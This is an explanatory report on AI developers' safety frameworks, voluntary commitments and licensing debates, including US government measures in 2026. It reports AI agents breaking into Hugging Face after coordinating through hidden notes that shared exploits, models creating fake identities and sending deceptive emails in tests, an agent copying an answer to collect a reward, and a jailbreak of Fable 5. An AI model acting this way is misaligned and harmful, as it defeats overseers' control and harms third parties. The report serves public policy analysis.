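# AI developers' safety practices and industry self-regulation: substitute for law or complement to it

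## Self-regulation, law and licensing

Self-regulation in the AI industry means that companies training AI models write their own safety rules, apply them and deal with their own breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others test their models for dangerous abilities, publish plans for handling what they find, and sign pledges with governments. Statutory rules, by contrast, come from a legislature, and a public authority or court can enforce them against a company that never agreed to them. Since 2023 the US federal government has relied mostly on the companies' own rules, while the European Union and several US states have passed laws. People disagree about whether company rules can replace laws or only complement them.

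### Basic terms

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company practice, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a frontier model from 2023 no longer counts as one. Legislators need a threshold that a court can apply, and US bills tend to base it on the amount of computation used to train the model, or on the developer's costs or revenue. The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from firms that build products on it.

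An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model could help with biological weapons, for example, a developer may compare its answers with those of experts, or run a trial that measures how much further novices get with the model than without it. In red-teaming, testers try to trick or push the model into doing what its safeguards should prevent.

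A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying severe risks, testing for them and deciding how to respond to the results. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these plans rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine of the twelve companies included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

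In principle, a threshold should be specific enough that two observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The UK government recommended this, but conceded in the same guide that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. Much of the argument over who should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold arises because someone has to use judgement where the tests are inadequate.

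### Five arrangements

"Self-regulation" covers arrangements that give power to quite different parties. Four questions help distinguish these arrangements from one another and from law: who writes the rule, who checks compliance, who can punish a breach, and who can stop a release.

At one end, a single developer has its own safety framework and no one else is involved. A voluntary commitment adds a public promise, which no law obliges the company to make or keep. Governments often ask for these promises and help to word them. Six companies signed one, known as the White House Accord, at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Existing law may still apply to some broken promises. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary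 Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has already acted against companies over unsubstantiated claims about AI without any AI-specific statute. It is much less certain that the agency would treat an abandoned safety pledge the same way.

A legislature can also require developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Legal scholars call this general strategy "meta-regulation", which *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese 2020) describes as a deliberate effort to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but leaves the developer to fill in the content.

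Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules for its members while a government agency oversees it. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says such a body has compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto its actions. The Cato Institute stresses that these organisations do far more than publish best practice, since they can investigate members, judge violations, impose financial penalties and bar firms from the market. AI has no such body yet. Most leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that it lacks statutory authority,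 compulsory membership and government oversight.

Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a covered model without official permission. This reverses the default, in which a developer acts first and answers for it later. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress has never enacted a licensing requirement for such models.

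| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who can punish a breach | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's self-regulation | The developer | The developer, or an auditor it chooses | The developer; outsiders can only criticise or take their business elsewhere | The developer |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | The developer, plus any outsiders it lets in | Nobody, under the promise itself | The developer |
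| Statutory duty to publish and follow a plan | The legislature sets the duty; the developer writes the plan | The developer and a public authority; in some states an outside auditor | A public authority, through the courts | The developer, unless the statute gives a court or agency that power |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The body's examiners | The body or the agency, subject to appeal | The body or the agency |
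| Licence | The legislature and a regulator | The regulator, or testers it accepts | The regulator and the courts | The regulator, by withholding permission |

Some proposals span more than one row. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, to which developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, submission would be voluntary at first, but the review would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. That requirement would be close to a licence, with an industry-funded body doing the regulator's work.

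### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model scores above 60 points on tests of whether it would help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company's new model scores 62, but the tests are noisy enough that a second run might give 58. The extra safeguards need another six weeks, and a rival is about to release a model of similar ability on Monday.

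If the developer regulates itself, its chief executive decides, perhaps after hearing from an internal safety committee. The executive can wait six weeks, order another run, judge the present safeguards good enough, or move the threshold, since all twelve frameworks that METR examined allow revision. People outside the company may never learn of the 62. A conscientious company will hold the model back, and for that model its own rule will have protected the public as well as a statute would. But the people deciding lose the most by waiting, and the rival will release its model on Monday regardless.

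A voluntary commitment leaves the same executive in charge but lets outsiders observe the decision. Suppose the company has promised early model access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CSIS counts five developers with agreements of this kind. CAISI's staff may find the 62 alarming and object, but the agreement doesn't let them block anything, and the rival may have promised less.

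The government does have other powers. As Thomas recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic switch off a model it had released, Fable 5, and later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. An official might therefore stop our developer's release after all, though the executive could not have known that from the promise alone.

If the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, the company still makes the first decision about release, but breaking the framework becomes illegal. If the framework rules out release above 60 without the stronger safeguards, releasing at 62 is a violation, and a public authority can take the developer to court, quite possibly after the model is already out. Enforcement then depends heavily on how the framework is worded. The version of xAI's framework quoted by METR outlines thresholds and procedures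 that the company "may utilize", which is hard to breach because it doesn't require the company to use them.

The law holds each developer to its own safety plan, and the plans measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks whether the model adds expected harm at a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law.

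A supervised self-regulatory organisation would hold both companies to the same threshold. Thomas, who advocates this approach, describes a very similar case. A developer whose model scores above the body's threshold must run a specified set of further safety tests and submit the results before deployment. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or the body blocks the release. A company that goes ahead anyway faces suspension of the model and fines with the force of federal law, and the supervising agency could sue if the body failed to act.

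For a score as close as 62, the body would probably require more testing, which Thomas includes among its lighter sanctions for borderline models. The developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. It would also be subject to a threshold that its competitors had helped to set, and some of them may have had commercial reasons for wanting it at 60 rather than 65.

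Under a licence, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. The chief executive's view of the 62 matters only as part of the application, along with the test results and the plan for safeguards. If the licensing rule covers the rival's model too, the rival also needs permission. It may already have it, in which case it releases on Monday while the developer waits. Developers still race under licensing, but they can no longer win by skipping the check.

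### Substitute, complement or delay

A voluntary measure is a substitute for law if it makes the law unnecessary. In the biological case, that would require both developers, not just one, to hold back a model above a sensible threshold without a statute requiring it, even when holding back is expensive. Trump's defence of the 2026 Accord leaned toward treating self-regulation as a substitute. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued, in Duball's account, that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That difficulty is real and gives self-regulation an advantage in knowledge, but it does not show that companies will act on what they know when a rival is about to release a model.

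Self-regulation and law are complements if each works better with the other. A company's framework can supply technical detail that legislators could not write or keep up to date, and a law can attach consequences to the framework and cover companies that would otherwise make no commitments. The Biden administration presented its 2023 pledges this way, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* paired them with a plan to pursue bipartisan legislation. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts self-regulatory organisations as part of AI regulation but not the whole of it. In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding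 federal standards.

There is a third possibility: a voluntary measure can delay a law without achieving what the law would have. Legislators who have just watched chief executives sign a pledge may feel less pressure to act, and the pledge may then turn out to be weak. This is hard to prove, because one has to know what the legislature would have done otherwise. The 2026 Accord shows the difficulty. Duball calls it a stopgap to federal legislation, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start". But Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was already at an impasse, so the Accord may have delayed nothing.

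Self-regulation can also become a substitute for law simply because the law is weak. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a 2026 law article, argues that recent Supreme Court doctrine has reduced federal agencies' leverage, and that industry self-regulation will become a primary means of governing AI in the United States in the near term. Even if that forecast is right, self-regulation could still fail to hold back an unsafe model.

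### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies made the first White House commitments, and the number of signatories later reached sixteen. The first safety framework followed in September, and in November a summit in Britain produced the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories according to MeriTalk. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union enacted its AI Act that June, and in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, a stricter predecessor of S.B. 53. Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December. The New Delhi summit of 2026 issued a declaration stressing "industry-led voluntary measures", and in April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. In June the White House issued an executive order on voluntary pre-release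 access for government testers, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined. In July *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all backed outside testing and bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. A White House meeting in early August led to another voluntary framework (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 talks that King Charles had convened between AI companies and others produced the Dumfries House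 Principles. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

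## Licensing as a check on internal safety practices

A careful developer has trouble proving that it is careful. It can publish a good safety framework and follow it, but a careless rival can publish much the same document, and customers can't tell which company is careful. Under a licensing system, an official body would inspect both companies and let only the careful one release its model. OpenAI and Microsoft asked US politicians for such a system in May 2023.

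### What OpenAI and Microsoft asked for

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for the licensing of large AI models at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). He said government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems and proposed a US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). CryptoSlate's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for AI to be regulated* lists three parts of the plan: a licensing body for large models, a set of safety standards, and compulsory independent audits. Applicants would have had to meet the standards and let outside auditors check that they did.

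Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed Altman's call nine days later and filled in much of the detail. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) proposed that a new regulator license a small class of "highly capable" models. Smith would have defined the class by training computation at first and by dangerous capabilities soon afterwards, because he expected more efficient training methods to make computation a poor guide. To get a licence, a developer would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have internal and external experts test it extensively, and pass several checkpoints. The assessed risk would determine how the developer could deploy the model, and monitoring would continue after release.

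Smith also wanted to license the data centres that run such models. An operator would have to show adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly compliance with export controls. The regulator could use data centres to enforce the rules, since operators could report any computing use that looked like a large training run. Smith praised the safety standards that US developers had imposed on themselves, but he didn't want society to depend on "good judgment and self-restraint alone". Microsoft still supported a coordinated global licensing regime that October, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

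Both companies were well placed to get the first licences. Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and it sold access to them through its own cloud. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, though it is a good reason to check it step by step. Neither Altman nor Smith laid it out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see for themselves whether a developer's internal safety practices are sound.
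2. A licensing body can tell sound practices from unsound ones.
3. A licence makes that judgement credible and binds every competitor.
4. The gain in safety exceeds the cost in delay and in barriers to new companies.

### Seeing inside a developer

Some outside testing already happens without a licensing law. Smith pointed out that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and had found neither capable enough to do so. Voluntary access may therefore be sufficient.

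But outside testers see what the developer chooses to show them, and problems can start long before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Nolan relays an account that OpenAI's researchers gave publicly in August, which traced the breach back to early May. Agents in tests of an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and assigned tasks.

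Outsiders seem to see too little of developers' internal practices. A licensing body that only read documents might not see much more, because an inspector checking whether OpenAI had a reasonable safety plan would not have found the notes. The licensing body would need access to the company's records and would have to start well before release, which is one reason to prefer Smith's notice of training runs to a single review at the end.

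### Telling sound practices from unsound ones

The argument's weakest assumption is that a regulator can recognise sound practices. The regulator needs tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones and staff who can interpret the results. Both requirements posed problems in the case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, over a fairly narrow question.

Anthropic had released the model with safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around those safeguards. The government learned of it, and the Commerce Department restricted access to the model three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models.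 Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak worked but gave attackers no new capability.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But it also pointed out a gap that exists regardless of the results. The industry has no agreed way to grade how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A licensing body set up in 2023 would have had to decide such cases without even a draft standard.

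Government expertise is scarce too. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) describes full risk assessments by a government agency as ideal, but lists the capacity to do them among the things still to be built. After the Fable 5 dispute, the company promised to lend technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. Such help should improve the tests, but it also makes the evaluators dependent on a company they are assessing.

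Advocates can reply that the regulator need not do everything itself, since both Altman and Smith wanted outside experts involved. Some government testers are also already good. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had turned off key safeguards and allowed internet access, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, and its researchers couldn't fully explain the behaviour.

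A licensing body with staff of that quality could detect many problems, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and technical findings don't always settle the official decision. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had taken Fable 5 off the market. CAISI's researchers examined the model's safeguards from before and after the restriction and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

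### How much a licence proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 70% of the developers who apply have sound practices, and that 95% of the sound ones pass. Suppose also that the regulator is lax, so that 60% of the unsound ones pass as well. The probability that a licensed developer is sound is then

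(0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.665 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.79.

A pass raises confidence that an applicant is sound from 70% to about 79%. If a stricter regulator passes only 20% of unsound applicants, the same calculation gives about 92%. The difference is easier to see with 1,000 applicants, 700 sound and 300 unsound.

| | Lax regulator (60% of unsound applicants pass) | Strict regulator (20% pass) |
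|---|---|---|
| Sound developers licensed | 665 | 665 |
| Unsound developers licensed | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that a licensed developer is sound | 79% | 92% |
| Sound developers refused | 35 | 35 |
| Unsound developers refused | 120 | 240 |

Even the lax regulator keeps 120 unsound developers out of the market, so its licensing can do some good although a licence is poor evidence that the company holding it is sound. The danger is that the public will trust these licences as if 92% of the holders were sound, rather than 79%, and become less vigilant.

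Retesting makes a licence less informative if the tests are noisy. Suppose applicants who fail can retake the test once without changing anything, and the second result is independent of the first. Under the lax regulator, 84% of unsound developers would then pass, and a licence would raise confidence that a developer is sound to only about 73%. Rules about resubmission therefore matter nearly as much as the test itself.

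The value of a licence also depends on how many developers are assumed to be sound beforehand. If Smith was right that the leading US developers already held themselves to high standards, and say 95% of them were sound, a pass from the lax regulator would raise confidence only to about 97%. Because a licence adds most where trust is lowest, it is more useful as a check on newcomers and careless firms than as a certificate for the companies that proposed it.

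### Approving a product that keeps changing

Inspectors test a model at one point in time, but its developer keeps changing it and users keep finding new uses for it. Smith admitted that Microsoft had "sometimes only learned about the outer bounds of model capabilities" from controlled releases with users, despite rigorous testing beforehand. A regulator testing the same models before release would presumably have missed those capabilities too.

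Fable 5 changed within weeks of its launch. In response to the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. For biology, Anthropic had launched with a very broad classifier and then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow benign uses. Anthropic estimated that getting the rules right first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Requiring a regulator to approve every such change would slow down repairs, but if the regulator approved only the launch version, its approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

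The usual answer is to attach conditions to the license that continue after release and to let the regulator withdraw permission. Smith's plan included continued monitoring for this reason. This is a good answer, but it turns a one-time inspection into permanent supervision, which requires more of the expert staff that governments lack.

### Binding the competition

In the earlier example of a developer whose model scored 62, licensing had one clear advantage because the rival could not gain by skipping the check. This advantage holds only when the regulator can reach the rival. Smith conceded in 2023 that it was "trivial" to move model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, between countries, and he wanted licensing to be a basis for international cooperation. Foreign developers who publish their weights for anyone to download are the hardest to regulate.

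Five Democratic members of the US Senate (2026) pressed this point in a letter to the administration on 3 August, warning that customers who couldn't predict whether the US government would cut off an American model might switch to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension, though share prices move for many reasons. Their more telling example is the company that OpenAI's agents had breached, which turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of the requests involved. The American models' safeguards caused this without any licensing requirement, but a licensing body that demanded stronger safeguards could produce more cases like it.

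A regulator could close part of the gap by forbidding licensed data centres to run unlicensed models, foreign or domestic. This would cover most large-scale commercial use inside the country, but not copies that people run on their own machines. A national licence can therefore usefully bind companies that compete for the same business customers, but it cannot bind every competitor, which the simple form of the argument requires.

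### Delay and barriers to entry

Licensing costs established companies less than it costs newcomers. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* reported on a speech in which Microsoft's Brad Smith called for licences before deployment, and noted that the plan could shield established companies from competition. Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, while a start-up would have to pay for such a team before it could sell anything. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* judged Sam Altman's licensing plan not ready to be adopted.

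Smith replied that the rules should leave most of the industry alone and cover only a few very advanced models. A high threshold protects small firms, but it still leaves a barrier for a growing company, which would face the full cost of licensing just as it became a serious competitor. How much that matters depends on how this cost compares with the cost of training a frontier model, which most companies already cannot afford.

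Licensing delays every developer who applies. In the illustrative figures, both regulators make all 700 sound developers wait, but the lax one stops only half as many unsound developers as the strict one. Whether stopping them justifies the delay depends on how bad an unsound release would be. A few weeks' wait looks justified if the release might contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but not if the worst likely result is some extra help with routine hacking. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about how bad a release would be, and better inspection procedures wouldn't change their minds.

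### Anthropic's framework: blocking without prior permission

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework that would let government stop a dangerous model without requiring anyone to apply for a licence. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the framework, calls for legal authority to "block or deter" deployment. That authority would go beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress.

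The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic suggested adding a capability threshold later, in case dangerous models became cheaper to train.

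A covered developer would test its models for each risk and publish a summary of the results. It would publish and follow a safety framework, certify its compliance every year, and issue a risk report at least every six months. When it released a materially more capable model or weakened the safeguards on a comparable one, it would publish a system card, a document describing tests and safeguards. It would have to report serious safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator and give the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models.

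Anthropic offered the blocking power as a set of options. The agency could act if the required documents or evaluation were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found that the deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could then seek fines, forbid the company to deploy further covered models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One optional limit would require the agency to go to court for any of these measures, and another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

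Relying on independent evaluators is a clever response to the shortage of government expertise, because the agency would mostly have to check whether a competent outsider had done the work. But Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist. Under the strictest version of the limits, the agency could do nothing if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists had spotted. Since the agency would look at models "as deployed", it might also step in only after the first dangerous release, which is the outcome the licensing advocates of 2023 wanted to prevent. Anthropic accepted more of this risk in return for less delay and less official discretion.

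### The government's measures, June to August 2026

According to Tech Policy Press, some Trump administration officials had publicly likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. But the president
signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

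Trump instead told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the scheme.

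Ten days after the signing, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two new models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this directive did not meet that standard.

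The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified its most likely basis as a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Extending one to every foreign national, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

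For eighteen days, Anthropic's models were subject to a literal licence requirement, though it covered access by foreigners rather than release. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so or circumstances changed.

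On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, not under an order. Altman, who had asked Congress for licensing three years earlier, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

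Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, but sources told Semafor that the same companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if officials revised the draft after the edits.

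The White House did not plan to release its AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threshold for covering a model is classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order did not classify the framework itself. Nolan pieced together some of its terms from reports and unnamed sources. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit versions close to launch. Several officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review, and the company's own staff may have limited access to the model during it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer closed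 models that look government-approved.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called this a "de facto licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with R Street about regulation, used nearly the same words. The label is only partly right, because the order still disclaims licensing, OpenAI formally agreed to wait, and a developer could in principle decline to take part. But it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product within hours. Two developers in one summer are not much evidence of a settled system, but their cases show that "voluntary" no longer fully described the arrangement.

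The present arrangement lacks much of what Altman and Smith wanted from licensing. Their case depended on known standards and on rules that bound every leading developer. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use the arrangement to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, and points out that the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over a separate national-security designation. The Center accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The five senators asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority and a route of appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and argued that a predictable process would ultimately need a statute.

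Secrecy also reduces what anyone can learn from the government's approval. People who know that GPT-5.6 passed its review cannot tell whether that review was more like the lax regulator's or the strict one's unless they also know what officials tested and how often an unsafe model would have passed.

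## Developers testing and measuring their own models

Most of the people who understand a new frontier model work for the company that trained it. Opponents of licensing argue that the company should therefore test the model itself and answer for the results. Their argument depends on developers being better placed than an outside authority to find out what a model can do, not on developers being especially virtuous.

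### The developer's advantages

A developer has the model's weights, its training records and early versions without safeguards. Outsiders usually get much less. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes what OpenAI learned from its own records after the Hugging Face breach. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings whenever their proper tools were missing or broken, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned the reward for finishing the task. An outsider testing the finished model might have noticed this habit, but could not have traced it to the rewards or changed them.

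Developers can also test earlier, checking a model every few weeks during training, while it is still easy to change course. Some dangerous models never become products. According to OpenAI, the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that the company used only internally, so a licence that applied at release would not have covered it.

Speed matters after release too, because each repair like the one to Fable 5's classifier requires another round of tests. A developer can run them overnight, while a government office that examines several companies' models may have a backlog.

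Another argument for having developers test their own models is that it leaves them responsible for the results. If a regulator certifies a model that later causes harm, the developer can point to the certificate. A developer that did its own measuring has no such excuse, and it pays for the tests out of the model's revenue. This is a good reason to make developers test, but a weaker reason to let them test alone, because a company has to answer for its results only if someone has the power to make it do so. Smith's licensing plan also had developers doing much of the testing, so the disagreement is about who decides when the results are unclear or inconvenient.

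President Trump made a simpler version of the case when he remarked that outsiders struggle to get into such complex models. Duball reports that Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch bad actors afterwards, and that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. This division of labour could work against a criminal who misuses a model, but it fits less well when a developer's own test goes wrong and nobody intended harm. Complexity is also a problem for insiders. OpenAI's staff saw some of what their agents were doing weeks before the breach and misjudged how serious it was.

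### Meta's proposal

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer still refusing to submit its models for federal review. Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons in August. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and warns against leaving superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, to a few institutions. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). If he is right, an office that can approve or block models is dangerous even if its staff are competent.

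That worry is reasonable, given how the Commerce Department treated Fable 5. But leaving the decision to developers also concentrates power, since a few chief executives would decide which models are safe enough. Zuckerberg proposes distributing the technology widely in response. This helps balance the power of users against institutions, but it does little to check a company's judgement about its own unreleased model.

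Zuckerberg also wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership in the race with China. Trump's June order allowed the government early access for up to about a month. If every American release waited 30 days, the American lead would shrink by a month once. It would not shrink further with each new model unless the wait also slowed work on the next one. That could happen, because developers learn from users and pay for training partly with revenue. But if the lead is much longer than a month, Zuckerberg's argument depends on the wait slowing later work.

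Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted frontier developers to cooperate closely with the government and thought government policy would be necessary. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical part of the proposal. Companies would share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training, and there would be no review before release.

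Early access would address a weakness of licensing, because officials could learn about a dangerous ability months before launch. But a partly trained model may be much weaker than the finished one, since developers add many skills late in training and others by connecting the model to tools. Officials who saw only the early version could underestimate the released one, and they would depend on Meta's engineers to explain what they saw. If they found something alarming, the proposal gives them no power except to tell Meta.

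The other large developers put the last word elsewhere. Pielemeier and colleagues compared Meta's position with the policy statements of four rivals:

| Company | Who would judge a model before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could test models and block dangerous ones |
| OpenAI | CAISI as the central testing body; OpenAI doesn't address whether it could halt a release |
| Google | The developer, which would certify its own model to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
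| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A regulator, through a licence |
| Meta | The developer, after sharing partly trained models with the government |

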